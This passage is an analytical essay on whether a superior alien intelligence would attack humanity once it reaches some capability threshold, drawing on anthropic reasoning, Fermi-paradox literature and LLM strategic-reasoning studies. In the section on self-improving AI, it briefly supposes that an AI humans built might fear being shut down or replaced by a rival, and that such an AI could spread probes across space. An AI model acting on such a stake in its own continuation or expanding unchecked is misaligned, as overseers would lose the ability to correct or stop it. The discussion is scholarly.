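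Sagan and Newman wanted to explain why wise civilisations would not send out such probes. If they were right, a wise civilisation would also have a reason to stop a reckless one from sending them.

The physicist Frank Tipler, whose work they were answering, had already conceded that copying errors could be dangerous, but he pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can design a machine not to reproduce wrongly. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) supports this point, noting that engineers already copy data with very low error rates. Ellery adds that designers could limit the number of generations, much as living cells can divide only so many times. These measures would make the machines safer, but a superior intelligence would have to trust humans to use them every time.

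Ellery regards self-replication as a near-term capability that humans may develop before interstellar engines. The first such machine might be a factory on the Moon, which NASA studied as early as 1982. Observers around another star probably wouldn't see it. Even within the Solar System, Ellery expects the traces of asteroid processing to be hard to tell from natural ones. A probe watching the Moon could see the factory much more easily and act before it had copied itself. At that stage, the probe could end the danger by destroying only the factory.

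### Self-improving AI

If humans created an AI that kept improving itself, it might send probes into space at close to the speed of light. Turchin counts this among the main ways humanity could destroy other civilisations or prevent them from arising. He thinks even an AI friendly to humans would pose this danger, since it might still settle every planet it reached.

This makes AI more likely than most human capabilities to alarm a far superior mind. Such a mind might have nothing to fear from humans themselves but much to fear from an AI they could build, which might soon equal it. Turchin also expects that humanity could repel the most plausible kinds of attack if it had its own advanced AI, which would give such a mind a reason to act early.

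In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may already have norms that apply to new superintelligences. He argues that humans may have moral and prudential reasons to build one that respects these norms, and that it may be unwise to insist on human norms at all costs. If he is right, the kind of AI humans build could matter more than the fact that they build one. *What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what aliens and advanced AIs want and whether they would come to think alike.

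A distant astronomer could not see software running in a data centre. The first visible sign might be the wave of probes, and if it moved at nearly the speed of light, it would arrive soon after it was seen. Only an observer close enough to follow human research could use self-improving AI as its threshold. Turchin's hidden machines could do this, but a civilisation watching from its own star could not. An AI that humans had already built could follow their research more easily still, though it might worry more about their power to shut it down or build it a rival.

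### Instruments able to find hidden probes

Better telescopes would threaten a hidden probe by exposing it. Humans might then destroy it, or capture it and learn how it works. Losing one probe might hardly matter to a civilisation with millions of them, but discovery might matter to a probe that had to stay secret to do its job. The probe could also notice the danger directly, by detecting a radar beam or an approaching spacecraft.

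Humans currently have little chance of detecting a probe in the Solar System. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that most of the Solar System has not been observed at high resolution, and that active probes are easier to find if they communicate or give off waste heat. A silent, cold probe could be quite close without being noticed. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that even the Arecibo radar, the strongest radio transmitter ever built, could detect a reflective balloon 41 metres wide only within about 22 million kilometres, which is closer than Venus ever comes to Earth. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports that telescope searches near Earth in the early 1980s found nothing, and proposes looking for flashes of sunlight reflected from artificial surfaces.

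The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which recently started its survey, may make a probe harder to hide. *The Robots are Coming* (2026) describes how software could pick out unusual objects in the observatory's data, including any that accelerate in ways gravity does not explain. At least 98 percent of known Solar System objects fall below a certain limit for this acceleration, so anything above it would deserve a second look. A probe that fired its engine might stand out. Astronomers could therefore cross the threshold of detecting a probe during a routine survey, and their computers might flag it before any human looks at the data.

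However, some watchers might want humans to find them. Ellery suggests that visiting probes, in exchange for the resources they used, may have buried gifts on the Moon where only a technologically advanced species could detect and reach them. Baum and colleagues describe hidden observers who might reveal themselves once humanity reached a milestone such as sustainable development or international unity. Like Bracewell's sentinel, they would make contact instead of attacking when humanity crossed their threshold.

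### Expansion beyond Earth

Korhonen thinks humans could have their first permanent settlement in space within 100 to 200 years, and that people living there might survive an attack and later retaliate. A superior intelligence might therefore prefer to strike before such settlements exist.

Humans would also use matter and territory that others might need. Turchin points out that settling a habitable planet could prevent a civilisation from arising there. Even making Mars habitable would kill any bacteria living beneath its surface.

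In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) proposes that expansion becomes hard to stop once AI can maintain and extend a civilisation's industry beyond its home planet with little help from living beings. This requires long-term planning by AI, autonomous robots, the use of local materials, the manufacture of critical parts, computers that run for centuries and the means to launch probes to nearby stars. Ivliev places humanity roughly 50 to 200 years from this point, though he calls the estimate heuristic. He mentions that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite designed as an orbital data centre, ahead of a filing for up to a million of them, and that the long-range plans include manufacturing on the Moon. He treats these as commercial ambitions that may not succeed.

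Ivliev also expects this sort of expansion to be quiet. A civilisation could visit the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light years by launching one small probe a year for 10,000 years. The probes could lie dormant for long periods and produce little waste heat. A distant observer who feared such a programme might easily overlook it.

An attacker that is in no danger itself could still have a reason to act if it wanted to protect others. Baum and colleagues describe extraterrestrials who value all civilisations and might fear that a rapidly expanding humanity would wipe out others, as it has wiped out many species on Earth. In the decision rule, *L* would then include losses to third parties. Baum and colleagues call such an attack preemptive, though it would be preventive in the sense used here, and they do not estimate its probability.

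They suggest that humanity's rapid, destructive expansion on Earth and the resulting changes in the atmosphere might alarm such an ETI. They therefore advise against sending messages that reveal environmental damage, such as a record of rising carbon dioxide. They also advise against denying the damage, because the ETI might already know about it and catch humans in a lie.

A changing atmosphere is weak evidence of a threat to other stars. Carbon dioxide has natural sources, and even unmistakable industrial pollution does not show that its makers can leave their planet. Atmospheric changes can also be evidence of restraint. Sheikh and colleagues note that nitrogen dioxide levels are now two to three times lower than their 1980 peak, and they cite the ozone hole's recovery as a case of humans phasing out a harmful technology. An ETI that cared about civilisations would have good reason to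 watch for such changes before deciding that humanity could not be trusted.

### Why humans cannot find the threshold

Humans can list their own capabilities, but the threshold also depends on what could hurt the superior intelligence. A Voyager probe is harmless to almost any planet, but an object of the same mass could destroy a vessel moving at nearly the speed of light. Humans could not learn this by studying Voyager unless they also knew that such vessels existed and where they were going.

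The trigger also depends on what the superior intelligence values. An intelligence that only wanted to protect its own resources might not care what humans did to bacteria on Mars, but one that valued all life might see harming them as proof that humans were dangerous.

A more advanced intelligence can react only to what it knows. A civilisation 50 light years away might detect a radar but know nothing of an AI laboratory, while a probe in the Solar System might know of both. Either might misread what it saw. Two observers with the same values could therefore see quite different human activities as the trigger.

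A technology's intended use is a poor guide to whether it could be the trigger. Turchin considers a light-speed wave of destruction started by an alien accident, but a human experiment could also start one. The physicists would be trying to learn about particles, and humans might never think of the experiment as a military capability, but every civilisation in the wave's path would have an interest in stopping the physicists.

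A superior intelligence might also tolerate several capabilities separately but be alarmed by their combination. For example, it might accept AI that stayed on Earth and slow probes that could not copy themselves, but object once humans combined AI with self-replication. The last step could be a small engineering improvement that attracted little attention on Earth. Humans could give up fast probes as a precaution, but this would not help if the intelligence was worried about human telescopes.

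## What humanity's survival so far does and does not show

Nothing has attacked humans, although they already have several capabilities that might alarm a superior intelligence, including radio, planetary radar, nuclear weapons and spacecraft that leave the Solar System. This is limited evidence of safety, because a danger that begins only at a new level of capability would cause no harm before then. Humans also could not have observed a successful attack, since it would have left nobody to observe it. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion of evidence that arises because only survivors can observe it.

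### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Long survival is good evidence about dangers that have been present all along. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of the human species to put an upper limit on the total risk of extinction from natural causes, including causes that nobody has thought of. If the annual risk is *m*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *m*)ᵗ. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

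The calculation works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of a new risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand killed everyone, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times the study's most cautious bound.

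A threat threshold has the same effect. However hostile the superior intelligence was, it would have posed no danger for almost all of those 200,000 years, because humans had not yet done anything to provoke it. Only the years since humans acquired a capability are evidence about whether it is safe. Humans have used radio for about 125 years. By the one-in-ten standard, their survival since then rules out only an annual risk above about 1 in 55. For a capability acquired five years ago, survival rules out only an annual risk above 37 percent.

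Even these weak limits apply only if an attack would have had time to arrive. Surviving the radio age so far is no evidence about anyone more than about 63 light years away, because our signals would have to reach them and their response would then have to reach us.

The long record of survival is evidence against an attacker that objects to life itself. The oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has long been visible from space, and Turchin infers that it is not enough to trigger an attack, if one ignores the selection effect.

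### An illustration with ten stages

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a superior intelligence with a threat threshold exists. If it does, the threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten stages of human technology, and the intelligence wipes out humanity as soon as humans reach that stage. At the start, each stage therefore carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Now suppose humans have passed six stages safely.

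Humans had a 40 percent chance of getting this far if the superior intelligence exists, and were certain to if it doesn't. Of the original 100 percentage points of probability, 90 belong to the case where there is no such intelligence, and 4 to the case where there is one whose threshold still lies ahead. The other 6 belonged to attacks that would have happened by now, so survival rules them out. The probability that the intelligence exists has fallen to 4/94, or about 4.3 percent. But the remaining 4 points are divided evenly among only four stages, so the risk at the next one is 1/94, or about 1.1 percent, slightly more than the 1 percent at the start.

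If survival is no evidence about whether the intelligence exists, because only survivors can ask, the probability that it exists stays at 10 percent. If it does exist, the threshold must be at one of the four remaining stages, so the risk at the next stage is a quarter of 10 percent, or 2.5 percent.

| Stages passed safely | Chance that the intelligence exists, ordinary updating | Risk at the next stage, ordinary updating | Risk at the next stage if survival is no evidence |
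|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 10% |

The result would be different if the attacker had no threshold. If it had a 10 percent chance of striking at each stage, regardless of what humans could do, six safe stages would lower the risk at the next one from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. People who feel safer with each passing year may have this kind of danger in mind.

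The result also depends on where the threshold is likely to be. If the superior intelligence cared only about self-improving AI, and that was the seventh stage, surviving the first six would provide no evidence about it, and the risk at the seventh would still be the full 10 percent. If there was a 90 percent chance that its threshold lay in the first six stages, surviving them would lower the risk at the next stage to about 0.3 percent. An attacker that waits to save resources or gather information has some reason to set its threshold late, which makes early survival less reassuring.

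### Whether survival counts as evidence

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate the chance of catastrophes that can wipe out observers, an effect known as the anthropic shadow. In their example, there is an even chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and humans survive such an eruption one time in ten. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption and 5 survive one. Only 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past, so survivors who estimated the chance from that rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

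The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If a type of catastrophe always kills everyone, nobody will ever find one in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history for events of this kind. They say we should therefore take no comfort from the argument that particle colliders are safe because Earth has withstood more energetic natural collisions for about 4.5 billion years. Extermination by a superior intelligence would also leave no survivors, so the same reasoning leads to the 2.5 percent in the illustration.

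Turchin's conclusion in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) is even closer to the threshold scenario. He thinks the shadow usually makes us underestimate natural risks by only one or two orders of magnitude, but that some catastrophe may be long overdue, so that an unexpectedly small human action could set it off.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the idea of an anthropic shadow in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He agrees that if eruptions have a 50% chance of happening in each period, survivors will typically find them in only one period out of eleven. But he denies that someone who finds this frequency should multiply it by 5.5 to estimate the true rate, because long survival is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare.

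Suppose a civilisation looks back over 22 periods and finds two eruptions, neither of them fatal. Among civilisations that survive, this history is about 15 times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is one half as it is if the chance is one in eleven. But a civilisation is about 79,000 times as likely to survive all 22 periods if the chance is one in eleven. Together, these facts strongly favour one in eleven, which is also the frequency in the record. Thomas says that people who see an anthropic shadow neglect the difference in the chance of survival.

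He also asks whether it matters that survivors could not have observed anything but their own survival. If a fishing net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is little evidence of whether there are small ones. But if someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. The net could not have caught a small fish in either case, so this fact alone does not settle what the catch shows.

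In the main argument, Thomas compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can treat their survival as ordinary evidence. Jack can know everything she knows about Earth. The only other thing he knows is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. In the ten-stage illustration, a Martian who watched humans pass six stages would lower their estimate of the chance of a hostile intelligence from 10 percent to 4.3 percent. It is hard to see why humans with the same information should stay at 10 percent.

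Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend survival as evidence in another way. They accept that only a species with science can study its own record, but calculate that this changes their bounds by less than a factor of two if science arises by chance at a constant rate. If human species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually quickly and would find a short history behind them, whereas humans find a long one. This defence fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible. It also fails for stages of technology, because anyone who asks the question after the sixth stage must have passed all six, however unlikely that was. Treating survival as evidence about a threat threshold therefore has to rest on an argument like Thomas's.

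### The number of people who ever live

Thomas admits that his view depends on disputed choices about how to reason from one's own existence. An attack would reduce the number of people who ever live, and some philosophers think this matters to such reasoning. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two rival rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random member of some larger population of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is evidence for hypotheses that made it more likely, which tend to be those with large populations.

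Suppose that equally many people live after each of the ten stages, and that without an attack humanity would end after the last of these groups. One person in six lives between stages six and seven, as we do, if the attack comes at stage seven, but only one in ten does if no attack ever comes. Self-sampling therefore makes an early end more likely, and raises the risk at the next stage from 1.1 to 1.7 percent. The risk becomes about 12 percent if humanity would otherwise last for 100 such groups instead of ten. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which infers from how early we seem to live that humanity may end soon.

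Adding the self-indication assumption cancels this effect exactly and brings the figure back to 1.1 percent. But the assumption also creates a problem, because it strongly favours any theory on which the universe contains enormous numbers of people, almost regardless of other evidence. Brewer and colleagues prefer a method that considers both whether a particular observer exists and whether a random choice would pick that observer, so they keep the self-sampling step. Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and not worry about what this implies for somebody who has no idea who or where they are.

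His approach seems more sensible here, because otherwise a forecast about the next technology could depend heavily on how many people will live in the distant future. But under all of these rules, the next stage in the illustration is at least as dangerous as the first.

### Evidence from beyond Earth

Evidence that does not come from Earth's own past is less vulnerable to the selection effect. Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a passing star or black hole that destroys Earth. Astronomers can estimate this risk from what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood, without relying on Earth's survival so far.

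In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets in a similar way. If cosmic catastrophes often sterilised whole regions of space, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that had formed early. Earth formed relatively late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. However, this bound covers only catastrophes unrelated to human activities or technology, so it does not apply to an attack triggered by a human capability.

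For hostile probes, the closest equivalent is the game-theory analysis that Sandberg and Armstrong presented as a poster at the Royal Astronomical Society's 2013 National Astronomy Meeting. Turchin reports two reasons for their sceptical conclusion, humanity's survival and the absence of visible probe wars, but they are not equally strong.

Humanity's survival is decent evidence against there being a probe in the Solar System that attacks at the first sign of radio, since such a probe would have had more than a century to act. It is much weaker evidence against a probe that is waiting for something humans haven't done yet.

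The absence of visible wars in space is a more useful clue because it does not depend on humans having survived. If many civilisations had released deadly probes, some would presumably have met and fought. Turchin lists weapons they might use, including artificial supernovae and projectiles travelling close to the speed of light, and notes that astronomers observe nothing like this. But a single network of probes that had destroyed every rival, or had never had one, would have nothing to fight. Turchin also suggests that machines from a war billions of years ago could still be lying dormant, like land mines.

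MIT Technology Review's *Interstellar Predation Could Explain Fermi Paradox* (2011) reports an argument by the physicist Adrian Kent that civilisations have often met and competed for scarce resources, and that natural selection has left only those that keep quiet. One objection is that although many species on Earth use camouflage, they depend on one another and do not hide in isolation. Kent replies that evolution on a cosmic scale would be very different. If he is right, the galaxy could be dangerous even if it looks empty.

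Humans also observe no intelligent beings from elsewhere on Earth, which Michael Hart called "Fact A", according to Centauri Dreams. Ivliev extends this to quiet machines. At 1 percent of the speed of light, probes could cross the galaxy's disc in about 10 million years, less than 0.1 percent of its age. He therefore argues that if even one old civilisation capable of this had existed within reach, its probes should be here or nearby. The fact that none have been found counts against a hidden observer, but only to a limited extent, because people have not looked very far.

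Fact A may also be subject to a selection effect. If colonisers had taken over Earth long ago, humans would probably never have evolved to notice them. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, uses this effect to explain the silence. He proposes that the first civilisation to travel between the stars eradicates all the others, probably without noticing, as a construction crew destroys an anthill. By this reasoning, humans must be the first because they exist. If he is right, there is no older civilisation to attack humans, and humans are more likely to destroy other civilisations than to be destroyed by one.

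### How likely a hostile neighbour is

The illustration began with an invented 10 percent chance that a hostile superior intelligence exists. Researchers have not measured this chance, but some have estimated how likely it is that any other civilisation exists. They often use the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses about these factors as reliable. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain 1,000 other civilisations or none, the average is 500, which makes the silence seem very strange even though there is a 50 percent chance that nobody is there.

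After accounting for uncertainty, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that humans could easily be alone, and that seeing no sign of aliens is no reason to be pessimistic about human survival. New Space Economy's summary, *Paper: Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2023), gives a 30 to 52 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10 to 38 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe, based on estimates in the literature. Any other civilization in the galaxy may be less advanced than humans, friendly, or too far away to know that humans exist.

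Life appeared early in Earth's history, which might suggest that it starts easily and is common elsewhere, but Brewer and colleagues conclude that it could still be rare.

The self-indication assumption lowers the estimated chance that a civilisation like ours will survive long enough to expand across the cosmos, as Olson and Ord (2021) show in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*. Expanding civilisations would leave less room for others like us to arise, so the assumption favours a universe in which few civilisations expand. A survey that found no expanding civilisations would partly reverse this effect. Even if most civilisations fail soon after reaching our level, a hostile superior intelligence is only one of many possible causes, which also include nuclear war and engineered diseases.

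Turchin puts the chance of a nearby civilisation that has starships but has not yet reached Earth at one in 5 million. This estimate is fairly sensitive to its inputs. It would be one in 100,000 if ships moved at 1 percent of the speed of light instead of 10 percent and the ages of civilisations were spread over only 1 billion years.

The estimate depends even more on the assumption that a civilisation with starships will soon send them to most nearby stars. If one neighbour in 1,000 had the technology but preferred to stay in its own system, that alone would make such a neighbour 5,000 times as likely as Turchin's figure suggests. The single-system civilisation that Korhonen considers most fearful would be a neighbour of this kind.

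In a revised version of his 2018 paper, Turchin and David Denkenberger drop the one-in-5-million figure and consider a wave of self-replicating probes spreading through the universe. They assume that civilisations are typically a billion light years apart, that the wave moves at half the speed of light, and that humans will remain vulnerable for another 1,000 years, until they can use the full energy of a star. They estimate a two-in-a-million chance that the wave will arrive in that time. Their inputs seem to imply a lower chance, about one in 2 million, because the wave would take 2 billion years to cover the distance. For a conventional alien invasion this century, both versions of the paper give odds of about one in 40 million.

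None of these odds apply to a dormant probe that arrived long ago. Searching for such a probe is the best way to learn whether one is here.

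## How a more intelligent entity could misjudge what humans can do

A probe or distant civilisation watching Earth would also have to draw conclusions from limited evidence. A superior intelligence can only estimate *h*, the chance that humans will do it serious harm, and its estimate may be badly wrong even if it reasons far better than any human.

A more intelligent entity can infer more from the same data. From a radio signal, it might work out the transmitter's power, the length of the planet's day and perhaps some of the language. But it can't tell from the signal whether the senders are dangerous if a harmless species would be just as likely to send it. Under Bayes' rule, the entity multiplies its earlier odds that the senders are dangerous by how many times likelier a dangerous species is to send the signal than a harmless one. Here that number is 1, so the odds stay the same however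 well the entity analyses the signal, and it would need different evidence to change them.

### Old and misleading evidence

Evidence that crosses interstellar space is old when it arrives. Korhonen calculates that if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. Light would take about 200 years to reach the attacker, and the weapon would take at least as long to make the return journey, so the attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when the weapon arrived. With 100,000 civilisations, the spacing grows to about 430 light years and the delay to almost 900 years.

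An observer 200 light years away now sees the Earth of 1826, when steam railways had only just begun to carry passengers. A weapon it launched today at near light speed would reach the humans of 2226. The observer would therefore have to forecast 400 years of progress, and small errors would compound. If human energy use grew by 1 percent a year, it would multiply by more than 50, but at 3 percent a year it would multiply by about 136,000. Korhonen warns that an attacking force could arrive with technology centuries behind that of its intended victims.

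A probe in the Solar System hardly has this problem, since light takes only about four hours to get from Earth to Neptune. But an observer can misread even fresh evidence. Korhonen imagines a 16th-century invader approaching a modern seaside resort. He sees the sails of the pleasure boats and concludes that the locals are not much more advanced than he is and pose no threat to his war galleon.

The invader wrongly assumes that people use the best technology they have. People often keep an old technology for fun or education long after something better has replaced it, and the replacement may be harder to see from far away. Similarly, an alien listening to Earth's radio signals could not be sure whether they were the best humans could do or the hobby of a much more advanced species.

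A visible technology can also make its owners look more dangerous than they are. An observer might mistake a planetary radar's powerful beam for a weapon. It might also assume that anyone who can build the radar must have starships, because its own ancestors developed the two at about the same time, but Korhonen doubts that technology advances at the same pace in every culture.

A species that looks weak could be part of a trap. An advanced civilisation that feared its neighbours might build decoys that look like a primitive species, or secretly follow a real one, and then strike whoever attacked. Korhonen compares this to a hunter luring a bear with live bait. In the earlier example, if one weak-looking species in 20 were bait, and attacking it meant a loss of 100, the expected loss from attacking would rise from 3 to 8 and the threshold would rise from 3 to 8 percent.

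Experience with other species would help a superior intelligence judge humans, but it may not have any. Korhonen argues that it could judge an alien civilisation's strengths and weaknesses accurately only if it had fought others before and survived, and he expects such wars to be rare. It could also learn by watching, which is safer but takes many examples. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one species in 1,000 becomes dangerous, it would have to watch about 3,000 species from beginning to end without seeing a dangerous one. If civilisations are rare, humans might be the first it has met.

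### False alarms

Suppose the superior intelligence does have this experience and knows that one civilisation in 1,000 is dangerous. It also has a test that is right 99 percent of the time for dangerous and harmless civilisations alike. Among 100,000 civilisations, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged civilisations, or about 9 percent, are dangerous.

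Attacking on such an alarm might still be rational. With *L* at 100, ignoring the alarm means an expected loss of 9, while attacking means a loss of 3 in the original example. The superior intelligence therefore attacks all 1,098 species, although it knows that about ten out of every eleven are harmless. It would leave them all alone if a higher loss from attacking, or a moral reluctance to attack, raised its threshold to 12 or 23 percent, as in the earlier examples.

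The test also misses one of the 100 dangerous civilisations. A more sensitive test would miss fewer but would usually raise more false alarms, so the superior intelligence has to choose which mistake it would rather make. It may attack needlessly if it overestimates humans, but underestimating them may lead it to attack too late, or to use too weak a weapon and leave survivors who could retaliate.

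A more intelligent entity that overestimates how likely humans are to harm it will attack sooner, but one that overestimates how well they can hit back may not attack at all. If the two sides are negotiating, such errors can lead to an information failure, which Goldstein considers especially likely between humans and AI.

### Iraq's weapons

Western governments underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the Gulf War of 1991 and overestimated them before the invasion of 2003. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much larger and more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had believed. In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, but their search teams found no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group,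 which led the search, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile at around the same time.

The intelligence agencies assessing Iraq's weapons in 2002 had satellites, intercepted messages and far more money than the Iraqi government. But United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so much of the best evidence was four years old. Analysts remembered how much they had missed before 1991 and tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted he had lied.

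Saddam Hussein made the error more likely because he wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons. Iraq was a weak country trying to look strong, the reverse of Korhonen's bait. The bluff might have deterred Iran, but it also helped the United States make the case for an invasion.

The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles when they left in March 2003, but the invasion went ahead. People still disagree about how much the intelligence influenced the decision to invade, so Iraq is a better example of a powerful observer being wrong than of an error causing a war.

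### Whether clever reasoners expect too much of others

An observer that lacks evidence about others may assume that they think as it does. Researchers have studied this tendency in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models they tested were not superior intelligences. They had also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they should have known humans much better than an alien would.

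In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices in thousands of decisions between two gambles. A typical decision might be between a guaranteed $5 and an even chance of winning $10. The study defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with this rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

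When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rational rule but only 0.61 with what people had chosen. More capable models tended to assume that people were more rational. The correlation with the rule was 0.57 for the smaller of two Llama models and 0.80 for the larger. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what the humans had done.

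People make a similar mistake about one another. In an older experiment that Liu and colleagues repeated with the models, participants saw which sweets somebody had chosen and judged how much that person liked one of them. They reasoned as if the person were almost perfectly rational, and GPT-4o's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.97. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learn to see humans as more rational than they are because editors remove many mistakes from the books and articles used for training. A superior intelligence that knew humans mainly from their publications could get the same impression.

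A guessing game tests the same tendency. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so a player should guess about 33. If the others have worked this out too, the player should guess 22, and so on. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all choose zero. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), humans typically stop after one or two steps of this reasoning, even when they have plenty of time and something to write with.

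In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave five models 16 versions of this game from earlier experiments with people, and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. The models mostly guessed lower than the people had. A player should guess lower than the others' average, so the lower guesses alone don't show that the models expected too much of their opponents. The table compares the models' average guesses in two 18-player games with the best guess, given how people had played.

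| | Against students | Against a game theory audience |
|---|---|---|
| People's average guess | 36.7 | 19.0 |
| Number to aim for | about 24 | about 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 0.7 |

All five models overestimated the students, although the two GPT models did so only slightly. Three of the five underestimated the game theory audience. The models had no live opponents and were told that they had the same skills and intelligence as the other players. This may have encouraged them to expect everyone else to reason as they did.

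*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 models played the game 50 times against each of three opponents, which differed only in being described as humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Among the 21 models that clearly distinguished humans from AIs, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. These models therefore played as if humans would not reason as far as machines. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, made no clear distinction or gave odd patterns of answers. Kim regards the distinction as a form of self-awareness, but a model could make it simply because it had learned that people rarely choose zero.

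Humans can also overrate machines. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player game against early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, in which the number closest to two-thirds of the average won. Both models picked 50. Anyone who chose zero because they expected perfectly rational opponents was badly wrong about them but still won, because two-thirds of the average was then about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A player can win despite misjudging its opponents, so a superior intelligence could win several conflicts without discovering that it had misunderstood its enemies.

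Clever reasoners do not always expect too much of others. The gamble experiment used models from 2024, and many newer models expect less of humans than of machines. It is also unclear how expecting too much of humans would affect a decision to attack. A superior intelligence that thought humans would follow the logic of the dark forest would expect them to shoot as soon as they could, and so overestimate *h*. One that thought humans too sensible to send a fast probe towards a star without first checking for inhabitants might underestimate *h*.

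### Whether it could gather more evidence

A far more intelligent entity would presumably know how little it knew about humans, and could look for more evidence before doing anything irreversible. Some experiments support this objection. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played rock-paper-scissors against computer programs that reasoned to different depths. Each program played 40 rounds, and the players saw the result of every round.

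By the end, GPT-5 was more accurate than humans at judging how deeply its opponent reasoned, for all three kinds of program. Its score rose as the programs became more sophisticated, while humans' scores fell slightly and those of DeepSeek, another model, fell sharply. In a second game, however, GPT-5 earned about as much as humans.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage in 300-round games against 15 programs. The most capable models tested won more often than humans and could beat more complex opponents. The researchers then searched for short computer programs that would predict each player's moves. The best one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in more detail than the best one for humans.

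Language models do not always use the evidence they get. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger models reasoned more deeply, but they did not revise their beliefs about the other players as a game went on. In *Not Yet* (2026), humans beat language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a limited force among several battlefields. The humans' rules of thumb worked better against the actual mix of opponents, while the models' strategies clustered around certain conspicuous numbers. A superior intelligence would presumably learn better than these models, but it would still need evidence to learn from.

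Rock-paper-scissors provides unusually good evidence about an opponent, because a player who misjudges the opponent loses a point and plays again. A superior intelligence could not find out how humans behave with self-replicating probes until humans had them, and by then it might be too late to stop them. It could study how humans have used earlier weapons, but this might be a poor guide. For example, humans have avoided nuclear war partly because they feared retaliation, which they might not fear from a species they believed to be helpless.

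More tests help most when their errors are unrelated. In the false-alarm example, the superior intelligence could run a second test on the 1,098 species that set off the first. If the second test is also right 99 percent of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, 108 alarms remain, and 98 of them are genuine. The second test would spare 989 harmless species but miss one additional dangerous species. It would be worth running if it took less than about 2.6 units of resources per alarm, nearly as much as the superior intelligence expects to lose by attacking.

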